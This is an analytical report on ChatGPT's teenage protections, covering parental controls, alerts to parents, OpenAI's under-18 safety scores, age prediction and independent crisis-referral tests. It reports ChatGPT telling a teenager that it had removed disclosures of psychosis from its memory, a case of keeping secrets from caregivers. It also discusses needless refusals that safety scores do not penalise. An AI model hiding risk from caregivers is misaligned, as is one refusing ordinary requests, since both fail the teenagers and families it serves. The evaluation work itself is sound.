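| Reduce sensitive content | Adds safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, roleplay and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use saved details to personalise replies | On, except in some regions |
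| Health | Allows the Health feature and its data connections | On where available |
| Codex network access | Lets code that ChatGPT Work runs connect to online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work visit public websites | On |
| Voice Mode | Allows spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Allows the teenager to create and edit images | On |
| Study mode | Starts new conversations in Study Mode | Off |
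| Study hours | Starts new conversations in Study Mode at set times | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

Only the first setting defaults to its more protective option. Some of the other defaults are reasonable, since voice and image generation are useful to teenagers. The default for model training is hard to reconcile with putting teenagers first, because OpenAI gets most of the benefit while the teenager loses privacy.

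Several of the controls are also weaker than their names suggest. Study hours do not block access to ChatGPT, and neither study setting applies to conversations in Projects or in GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot. Some changes to settings affect only new conversations, so an old one can continue under the old settings. Quiet hours block the account, but a child can use ChatGPT without signing in.

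Linking accounts can even loosen a protection, since a parent may be able to turn off the limit on sensitive content, which the teenager cannot do alone. OpenAI says that turning it off leaves the other teen protections in place. That seems a fair way to respect parents' judgement, as long as the remaining protections cover the severe harms.

If the parent or the teenager unlinks the accounts, the parent loses the controls and the alerts stop. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. If it misidentifies a teenager as an adult, the parental controls and the teenage protections would both end, although OpenAI notifies both people.

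Torney and Radesky argue, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. OpenAI could respond by publishing the share of teenage accounts that are linked to a parent's account, but it had not done so when Torney and Radesky wrote in August.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, though it may take a few hours before OpenAI can send the first one. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the September 2025 announcement, describes most of the process for a self-harm alert, and the help page adds what parents are told:

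1. Software detects possible signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
3. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or a notification on the phone, depending on the parent's contact details and preferences.
4. The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and, when available, links to support. OpenAI does not include the conversation, and its support staff will not supply a transcript if the parent asks.
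5. OpenAI advises the parent to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help them reach a professional, a crisis line or someone they trust.

In July 2026 OpenAI added a different kind of alert, which tells parents when it has deactivated their teenager's account for violent threats or activity. OpenAI says it does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. It consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. OpenAI says only that the review for deactivated accounts "may differ" from the one for self-harm. Because the alert depends on deactivation, parents may not hear about a worrying conversation that was not quite serious enough for OpenAI to deactivate the account.

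OpenAI added alerts for eating disorders after the August launch. Reviewers look for behaviour that "may be associated with disordered eating" and could signal a health concern, which sounds like a lower threshold than the "serious" concern required for self-harm alerts. The teenager who wanted to hide skipped meals could therefore trigger an alert, but only if the accounts were linked and the conversation was in the ordinary chat. OpenAI does not offer these alerts in ChatGPT Work or Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming.

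Human review delays alerts to parents, but it can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given week, and that the software flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 teenagers in danger and 999 who are not, so without review about 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. If reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones, parents would get 81 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. The parents of the other 19 teenagers in danger would get no alert.

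These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones. The things Torney and Radesky say they still need to know include how long an alert takes and what share of cases the alerts miss. This matters in practice because testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI disputes the assessment's findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

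### When an alert could do harm

An alert helps only if the parent responds well. Some teenagers think about suicide because a parent hits them or threatens to throw them out. That parent could learn from a self-harm alert that the child has been confiding in someone, and then punish the child or demand to see the phone. Leaving the transcript out of the alert helps a little, but a parent with access to the device can read the conversation there.

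Alerts could also discourage teenagers from asking for help. A 14-year-old who knows a parent may be told can say nothing, sign out or use a different chatbot. Teenagers with the most to fear from their parents would have the strongest reason to do so. If OpenAI hid the alerts from teenagers to prevent this, it would break its commitment to transparency.

OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes send an alert when there is no real danger, because it considers that better than silence. It says it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager. A teenager can refuse an invitation to link or unlink later.

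This addresses the problem of false alarms well, but it assumes that the parent will help. On its help page, OpenAI describes no exception for when the parent is the danger, and it doesn't say what a reviewer should do if the conversation mentions abuse. Unlinking is a poor option for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, because OpenAI notifies the parent.

OpenAI could reduce the problem by adapting its existing Trusted Contact feature, which lets an adult user choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious risk of suicide. A version for teenagers could let them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom reviewers could contact instead of the parent. OpenAI would have to check that the person was a suitable adult, which would take work and raise privacy problems.

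The objection is therefore a stronger reason to change who receives some alerts than to abolish them. Most parents are not abusive, and a teenager in immediate danger needs an adult nearby. Whether alerts deter teenagers from disclosing problems is an open question. OpenAI could study it by comparing how often teenagers mention self-harm before and after linking their accounts to a parent's, although teenagers who link may differ from those who refuse.

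### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that experts want OpenAI to prove it can be trusted before such products are given the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's own evidence so far consists mainly of the under-18 evaluations in its system cards. OpenAI published the first of these on 6 August 2026 in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for Sol and Luna, the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

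OpenAI took the prompts from some of the most challenging examples in real use, including adversarial ones, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer. It then scored how well each model followed OpenAI's standards for teenagers. The under-18 scores appear to work like those in the same document's general safety tests, which measure the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used, or whether people or another model graded the answers.

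| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities and age-restricted goods or services | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

The models did best on self-harm and sexual content and worst on eating disorders, where Sol failed about one hard case in five and its predecessor failed more than one in three. OpenAI warns that these scores do not estimate how often the models fail in typical use. The warning is fair, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases.

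In the document, OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the GPT-5.6 models and the GPT-5.5 versions, even though the eating-disorder score rose by 17 points. In a simple comparison of two independent samples, a rise that large would fall short of significance at the usual 5% level only if each model was tested on fewer than about 50 cases. With 50 cases, the margin of error on Sol's 80.8% would be about 11 points in either direction. Either the test set is very small or OpenAI's statement does not apply to every row of the table. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the number of prompts.

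The scores improved again in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in the two weakest, eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI says protection became more consistent because it changed its method and built the new teenage safety training into Astra's post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. It ran these tests with the under-18 protections switched on.

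### What the scores leave out

A response can avoid breaking policy without helping much. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT gives a kind but vague reply with no crisis referral, a grader looking only for forbidden content might pass it. This may partly explain why Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm while the Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 74% of replies mentioned a hotline, a professional or a medical resource. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures do not contradict each other.

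The scores also do not penalise needless refusals. A model that refused every request on a sensitive subject would score close to 100%, even though it would break the commitment to treat teens like teens. OpenAI measures excessive refusals for its models in general, and Astra improved on that measure too. But a separate figure for teenagers would show whether the stricter rules keep them from getting ordinary health information.

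Other parts of the rules have no score of their own. None of the six categories covers keeping secrets from caregivers, and the emotional reliance test does not score claims to have feelings separately. A single percentage also does not show how serious the failures were, because an answer with slightly too much gore counts the same as one with detailed instructions. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models but gives no minimum score for releasing a model to teenagers. It was already offering them GPT-5.5 Instant when that model scored 63.5% on eating disorders.

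Astra's under-18 scores apply only when ChatGPT classifies the user as a teenager. If age prediction misses a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date, the account gets the adult version. The tests also do not cover the alerts to parents, so a good score does not show that a parent would have been told about the conversation.

The most important omission is separate results for teenagers in long conversations, given what OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI tests long conversations using simulated users who adapt to the model's replies and try to draw out bad ones. On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages in these tests fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable messages tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant.

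OpenAI counts individual messages, not whole conversations, so the result may look better than it would to a user. If each reply had a 90.1% chance of being acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be lower. OpenAI also reports no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with live users, and it promised to keep monitoring after the release.

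ChatGPT for Teens launched 12 days later. The decline does not prove that teenagers were less safe, because the simulated users were adversarial and OpenAI did not design the test around the teenage protections. But OpenAI's commitment to put teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" gave it a reason to run the same test with those protections switched on and publish the result before the launch. In September, OpenAI reported significant gains for Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, but those results also cover users in general.

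## Age prediction: deciding who gets the teenage version

A teenager who signs up for ChatGPT with a false birth date gets the protections of ChatGPT for Teens only if OpenAI detects the false date. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction to do this. The California law named after Adam Raine makes detecting false dates a legal duty.

### How an account ends up in the teenage version

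At launch, OpenAI said its prediction model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page updated in November 2026, adds the general topics the user talks about. Presumably, an account that asks about algebra after school on weekdays looks younger than one that drafts invoices during working hours. OpenAI does not say how much weight each signal gets.

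If OpenAI estimates that a user is under 18, the user gets the teenage version even if they gave an adult birth date. OpenAI says it also defaults to the teenage version when it is not confident about the user's age or has incomplete information. It repeats the estimate over time, so an account can move to the teenage version after months in the adult one. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime.

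The default for uncertain cases matters most when an account is new. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) point out in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, that behavioural signals cannot establish a new user's age because there is no behaviour to examine yet. If OpenAI applied its default strictly, every new account would start in the teenage version and stay there until it had built up a history. OpenAI has not said that it does this, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has tested whether it does, using accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

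An adult whom the model has misclassified as a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside identity service. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If the user supplies a document, Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photograph. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified someone's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

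In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teenage version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. By November, the guarantee on its help page covered only adults who had lost the adult version after an updated age prediction. Other users have to check whether age verification is available for their account, and for some it is not.

The opposite mistake is harder to correct. OpenAI does not let parents verify a child's age, so if ChatGPT moves a linked teenager into the adult version, only the teenager can fix it, and they may prefer the adult version. OpenAI tells parents to direct the teenager to the "Verify age" option in the settings, but according to its other help page, accounts already identified as adult do not show that option. The teenager would have to open the verification page directly.

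The rules also vary by region. OpenAI said in January that age prediction would reach the European Union later, "in the coming weeks", to allow for local requirements. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. At launch, OpenAI gave Italian users 60 days after a prompt to verify their age before it disabled certain features. Elsewhere, someone who ignores the prompt stays in the teenage version.

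### Other ways to establish a user's age

Rescorla and his co-authors judge each method by how accurate it is, how available it is to legitimate users, how well it protects privacy and how hard it is to circumvent. They conclude that no single method is good enough alone. The table applies their criteria to the main options for a general-purpose assistant.

| Method | Accuracy | Who has trouble using it | What the user gives up | A way around it |
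|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Depends on the user's honesty | Almost nobody | A birth date | Enter a false date |
| Identity document | High | People without one, including many minors | Name, face and document | Get an adult to help |
| Facial estimation | Good for older adults, poor near the age limit | Young-looking adults and people who cannot show their face | An image of the face | Use forged video or an adult's face |
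| Age prediction from behaviour | Unpublished for ChatGPT | New users with no history | Continuing analysis of their use | Use ChatGPT without signing in |
| Signal from a device or app store | Depends on how the device learned the age | People whose device sends no signal | Little, if the check stays on the device | Use another device |

ChatGPT relied mainly on users' self-declared ages until January 2026. TechRepublic reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, used a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found weaknesses in ChatGPT's age assurance. Age prediction is an improvement in principle, because a false birth date alone no longer determines which version a user gets.

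Identity documents give an accurate age for the people who have them. However, Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a May 2026 post by Eric Rescorla, notes that about 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence. An ID check can therefore read every document correctly and still turn away many adults.

Facial estimation has a different weakness, its margin of error. Rescorla cites average errors for 13- to 17-year-olds of 2.67 years on low-resolution images in a US government test, and 1.1 years on sharper images in data from Yoti, a company that sells the technology. To keep minors out, operators usually require users to look two to five years older than the age limit. When users must look at least 20, the software rejects more than a third of 18-year-olds but only 0.12% of 30-year-olds.

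OpenAI's appeal process may work worst for the adults who need it most. The adults whom age prediction is most likely to mistake for minors are probably 18 or 19, since they may still be at school and ask about the same things. Rescorla estimates that about 20% of American 18-year-olds could not prove their age by either face or document, if the two kinds of failure are independent. Persona may do better than this estimate, but OpenAI has not published how many appeals succeed.

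Age signals from an app store or operating system would spare users from proving their age to each company. The phone would store the user's age, perhaps entered by a parent during set-up, and send the app only an age range. Rescorla and colleagues rate checks on the device among the most private designs, because neither the service nor an outside verifier needs to learn who the user is. Such checks are fairly easy to introduce on phones, where most apps come through a store that the phone's maker controls. They are less practical on laptops, where a student can open ChatGPT in a browser.

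Rescorla and his co-authors consider behavioural signals more suitable as a backup than as the main method. OpenAI uses them as its main check on a stated age and reserves documents and selfies for appeals. This spares most adults an identity check but leaves a new account's first conversations poorly covered. Adding a device signal, where one exists, would help fill that gap.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to KRDO, the state alleges that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism". OpenAI replies that it has an age prediction tool and gives the more protective version of ChatGPT to users whose age it is unsure of. Florida is right that ChatGPT does not require proof of age from everyone, but whether prediction is an adequate substitute depends on how often it is wrong.

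### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000,000 accounts are registered as adult, but 5% of them, or 50,000, belong to minors. The model correctly flags 80% of the minors (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (its false-positive rate).

The model then correctly places 40,000 minors in the teenage version and misses 10,000. It also wrongly places 47,500 of the 950,000 adults there. More than half of the accounts it flags belong to adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly, because adults outnumber minors 19 to 1. If only 1% of accounts belonged to minors, the same model would flag 8,000 minors and 49,500 adults, so about six out of seven flagged accounts would belong to adults.

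A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The model in the example classifies 94.25% of accounts correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would score higher, at 95%, without protecting anyone.

A prediction model typically scores each account on how likely the user is to be a minor, and OpenAI can change the balance by moving the threshold at which it applies the teenage version. The next table shows two more invented settings for the same million accounts.

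| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults misplaced | Share of flagged accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 60% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 30,000 | 20,000 | 9,500 | 76% |
| Middle: catches 80% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 40,000 | 10,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| Low: catches 90% of minors, flags 12% of adults | 45,000 | 5,000 | 114,000 | 28% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one puts 10,000 more minors in the teenage version, but also 38,000 more adults, or about four adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 13 adults for each extra minor. Only a better model or a second source of information can reduce both the number of minors missed and the number of adults misclassified.

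The number of adults misplaced for each additional child protected gives a precise meaning to Altman's claim that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. A company that accepts 13 misplaced adults per child ranks safety higher than one that accepts only four. The burden on those adults also depends on how easily they can appeal. If a two-minute selfie restores the full version, even 13 to one looks reasonable, since a missed 14-year-old gets the adult version and may never come to OpenAI's attention. The case for a low threshold is weaker if many adults cannot appeal successfully.

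### Adult content and the reported error rates

OpenAI introduced age prediction partly to protect teenagers, but it also said in its January announcement that the system would let it "treat adults like adults". In October 2025, Altman had said that this might include making erotica available to adults who had verified their age. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported, and compared the arrangement to age limits on R-rated films.

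The plan made misclassifying a teenager as an adult a more serious error, because the adult version would have included sexual conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. The advisers expected minors to find ways to access the erotic mode and feared users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

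According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal reported in the same article that the system was "at one point" classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its model performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

Later in March, the Financial Times also reported an error rate. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* gives it as more than 10% for the techniques in use since the start of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts it at about 10% in internal testing and interprets this as meaning one user in ten could be misclassified. Neither article specifies whether the errors were minors classified as adults, adults classified as minors, or both. The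 worked example shows that these are very different failures, so the Journal's figure is more informative.

A 12% miss rate means an 88% detection rate, which is better than the 80% in the example. But OpenAI could reach 88% with almost any model by setting the threshold low enough. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model is good without knowing what share of adults it wrongly placed in the teenage version at the same threshold.

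The press reports applied the 12% error rate to about 100 million weekly users under 18 and concluded that millions of minors could have reached erotic chats. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million, which is probably too high because teenagers who give their real age get the teenage version whatever the model predicts. The errors affect only teenagers who claim to be adults, and OpenAI has not published how many do.

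New York's proposed rules for its SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds, offer a standard for comparison. Rescorla lists the largest share of minors at each age whom a platform could mistake for adults:

| Age | Maximum share mistaken for adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

If a service had equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, these limits would allow an overall miss rate of 5.6%, less than half the reported 12%. ChatGPT's teenage users may be mostly 16 and 17, which would raise the allowance, but a 12% miss rate could meet the limits only if most of them were 17. The proposal does not cover ChatGPT, but it shows that a regulator can set a numerical limit and make it stricter for younger children. A single limit on the average would let a company offset many missed 13-year-olds with good results for older teenagers.

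It is also unclear how OpenAI measured the 12%, since it would have needed accounts whose owners' ages it already knew. It could have tested teenagers who state their real age, but they may use ChatGPT differently from those who lie about it. People who have verified their age through Persona are mostly adults who wanted to leave the teenage version. Testing either group could misrepresent the teenagers the system is meant to find.

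The Financial Times reported on 25 March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Investors doubted that the small commercial benefit justified the risk, and engineers had struggled to train models to produce legal sexual content without also producing illegal scenarios. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product.

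Shelving adult mode reduced the harm that could come to a teenager whom age prediction mistakes for an adult, but that teenager still goes without the teenage protections and parental alerts. It also removed one commercial reason to improve age prediction quickly.

OpenAI has not published a current detection rate or a false-positive rate, overall or for each year of age. It also has not disclosed the threshold, how much history the model needs before it accepts an adult birth date, or how many accounts it has moved into or out of the teenage version. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that OpenAI collected children's data without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. The missing figures would show whether age prediction is an appropriate step.

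### Privacy and free expression

Age prediction requires OpenAI to analyse adults' accounts as well as children's. In the worked example, it would have to score a million accounts to identify 40,000 minors. The signals include what people talk about. Some users tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages, and adults who know that what they discuss affects the score may avoid some topics.

OpenAI's best reply is that checking everyone's identity document may be worse, because it would collect far more sensitive data, while most people don't have to provide anything extra for age prediction. The company also has to process conversations anyway to answer them. But estimating a user's age from a request for help with a rash is still a new use of private material, and one the user didn't ask for.

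Users can email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction, or they can avoid it by verifying their age, which replaces the analysis of their behaviour with a selfie or document. Verification is not available to every account. OpenAI also hides the option in the settings of accounts it already treats as adult, so it is least visible to the adults who might want to verify in advance.

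Another objection to the identity check is that it puts faces and documents in the hands of a company that the user did not choose. Rescorla and colleagues note that people must trust this company not to misuse or lose their data, and that no technical barrier stops a verifier and a service from matching a person's identity to their activity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* (2026) describes a British petition against age checks that gathered 500,000 signatures within days in July 2025, and says that well-publicised breaches have deepened public distrust of these checks.

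Persona's seven-day limit is a meaningful protection because deleted images cannot be stolen. Users cannot confirm the deletion themselves, however, so an independent audit would make the promise more credible. OpenAI could also collect less data, since it may receive a user's full date of birth but needs to know only whether they are over 18. Rescorla et al. describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that few services use yet, which lets people prove they are in the right age range without revealing who they are.

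The privacy compromise that Altman defended in September 2025 is easier to justify when a service demands a document only after an uncertain age prediction, rather than from everybody. The justification is weaker for an adult who never lied about their age but has to show their face because a model misjudged it from their habits.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT placed some adults in the teenage version, and that they saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) notes that YouTube's similar system had also flagged adults. These complaints show that the error occurs but not how often, because people the system classified correctly had no reason to complain. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that even advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age", according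 to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen*.

One concern for free expression is that adults must give up some anonymity to read or write lawful material. Human Rights Research Center's *Age Assurance and the Erosion of Online Anonymity in the United States* (2026) argues that the old tick-box was ineffective but let people use the internet without identifying themselves. An adult novelist placed in the teenage version might find that ChatGPT will not help with a violent scene, and would have to verify their age through Persona to get that help. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) also considers bias and exclusion. A behavioural model could, for example, have a higher error rate for adults who have returned to school, and OpenAI has published no breakdown that would reveal this.

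OpenAI's approach limits the harm from misclassifying an adult, because an adult wrongly given the teenage version keeps the account and most of its functions. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish this kind of "safer default" from a system that blocks people entirely, as gambling and pornography sites do. A company can tolerate more misclassified adults under a safer default, so it can set a lower threshold for treating a user as a teenager.

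The children's-rights group 5Rights (2026) makes a related case for age assurance, arguing that it should be used to give children a suitable product. The group opposes blanket bans because they relieve companies of the work of designing such a product. By this reasoning, improving the teenage version also makes age prediction more acceptable, because an adult wrongly placed in a useful version loses less.

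It would also give teenagers less reason to lie about their age. Rescorla and colleagues expect minors to try less hard to get around safer defaults that do not spoil the service for them. But the homework reminders give some teenagers a practical reason to claim to be 18. The prediction uses topics and times of use, so a student who asks for essays every evening may still be classified as a minor.

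## Independent tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

Outsiders can test much of what OpenAI's published scores leave out, such as the alerts to parents and the study settings, by opening accounts and using them. The Youth AI Safety Institute published a large test of this kind on 7 October 2026, seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until independent testing shows the safety features work.

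An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI's objections seriously weaken some of the findings but barely affect others.

### How the institute ran its test

The institute had been testing teenage accounts before the launch, so it could run the same prompts again afterwards. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and mostly kept the default settings. Before the second round, they checked that OpenAI had switched on the new mode.

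The testers used 390 prompts about mental health for the crisis test. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource, so the institute could not pick out the prompts on which ChatGPT did badly. The testers separately recorded whether the reply encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, but this alone did not count as a pass.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* justifies the 95% pass mark by arguing that vigilance matters more than precision when a miss can be fatal, though it does not demand perfection. It describes 95% as a threshold for "clear crisis disclosures", but the 201 prompts seem to be broader, since the institute complains that ChatGPT tends to name hotlines only when a prompt contains explicit trigger language. 95% is a hard standard for the less explicit prompts, and the institute did not measure how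 a school counsellor would score on them.

The overall rating is less precise than the figures it is based on. The institute rates a product an unacceptable risk if a harm would have severe consequences and its likelihood is above the lowest of five levels, so ChatGPT would probably keep the same rating even if it halved its missed referrals.

The 2026 rating doesn't show that ChatGPT has become worse since 2025 either. Common Sense Media (2025) rated it "High Risk" that October, crediting OpenAI with meaningful progress but finding that safeguards weakened in long conversations. Three weeks later, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated ChatGPT and three other assistants "Unacceptable" for that use. The 2026 assessment combines the two test plans and adds new ones, and the institute warns against using the ratings to measure change.

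Philanthropy and industry fund the institute, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. OpenAI's money would give the institute a reason to be lenient, so it is a poor explanation for a harsh result. But an advocacy group may gain attention from an alarming finding. The best protections against either bias are the published method and the draft OpenAI received for factual review.

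### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

The table gives the results for the 201 prompts, all from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error for the change, calculated from the sample size.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | ±9 |
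| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | ±9 |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | ±10 |
| Gave any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 | ±8 |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | ±6 |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 | ±7 |

ChatGPT's failures were mostly omissions. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians who reviewed its replies judged much of the content sound. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to set a minimum number of calories or to help hide the behaviour from the teenager's mother, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told the teenager to see a paediatrician.

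Since 94% of replies encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, at most 6% suggested neither an adult nor one of the three resources. ChatGPT would pass, or come very close to passing, a looser standard that accepted either. The stricter standard is still defensible because some teenagers have no adult they can trust. For example, one of the characters the institute invented for its alert test was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father.

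The fall in hotline referrals was concentrated in a few topics:

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The share of ChatGPT's replies that gave any resource stayed at 88% for suicide and self-harm and rose from 78% to 83% for eating disorders, although none of the eating disorder replies named a hotline. Both topics are among the institute's five severe harms, and ChatGPT missed the 95% mark on both, as well as on psychosis and mania. The suicide and self-harm failure is the least certain, because a system with a true rate of 95% could score 88% by chance if that group contained fewer than about 40 prompts.

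ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 warranted one. A developer could pass the 95% test by attaching a hotline number to every reply, but teenagers would soon learn to skip it. A complete score would therefore include the false-positive rate on all 189 prompts that did not warrant a resource.

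After the launch, the replies were about half as long. Before it, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts included a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. Shorter replies may partly explain the drop in hotline mentions too, if ChatGPT now makes one suggestion where it used to make three. On matched mental-health prompts, the replies also became harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, partly because of clinical vocabulary.

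Some failures are serious even as single incidents. When a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, which conflicts with OpenAI's own rule on secrecy. Elsewhere, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about worsening psychosis to ask which of two replies the user preferred. It also asked for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating.

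### What the crisis figures can prove

The 201 prompts are a sample of what a teenager in trouble might write, so the 74% has a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/201), or about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. ChatGPT's true rate on prompts like these is probably between 68% and 80%.

ChatGPT failed to give a resource for about 52 of the 201 prompts, so its rate was far below 95%. A system that gave a resource 95% of the time would miss about 10 prompts, and almost never more than 20.

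The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is not quite true. Many concern the same condition, and ChatGPT's memory was on, so earlier messages could affect later replies. But 95% would fall within the margin of error only if the 201 prompts carried no more information than about 17 independent ones.

The institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed. Testers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a general medical resource, but there is little room to disagree about whether a reply names a hotline. For the true score to be 95%, testers would have had to miss a resource in about 42 of the 52 replies they marked as failures.

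The fall from 77% to 74%, however, may well be noise. Combining the standard errors of the two rounds gives a standard error for the difference of √(3.0² + 3.1²), or about 4.3 points, and so a margin of error of about 8 points. Using the same prompts twice can make the comparison more precise. Even so, a net loss of about six referrals would be statistically significant only if fewer than about ten prompts had changed result in either direction.

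The fall in mentions of hotlines and the rise in mentions of trusted adults are both slightly larger than their margins of error, so ChatGPT's replies probably did change. But new models may have caused the changes instead of the teenage settings, because the test periods were successive and OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 in August and GPT-6 Astra in September. To separate the two effects, the institute would have needed to run the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods. If replies to those accounts had also mentioned hotlines less often, the teenage settings would not be the cause.

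OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to users under 18 during the period studied. This could be true even if the institute is right, because the number of displays rises when more teenagers use ChatGPT, for example after the summer holidays, or when the assistant starts giving hotlines for substance use. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of crisis conversations on each topic in which a hotline appeared.

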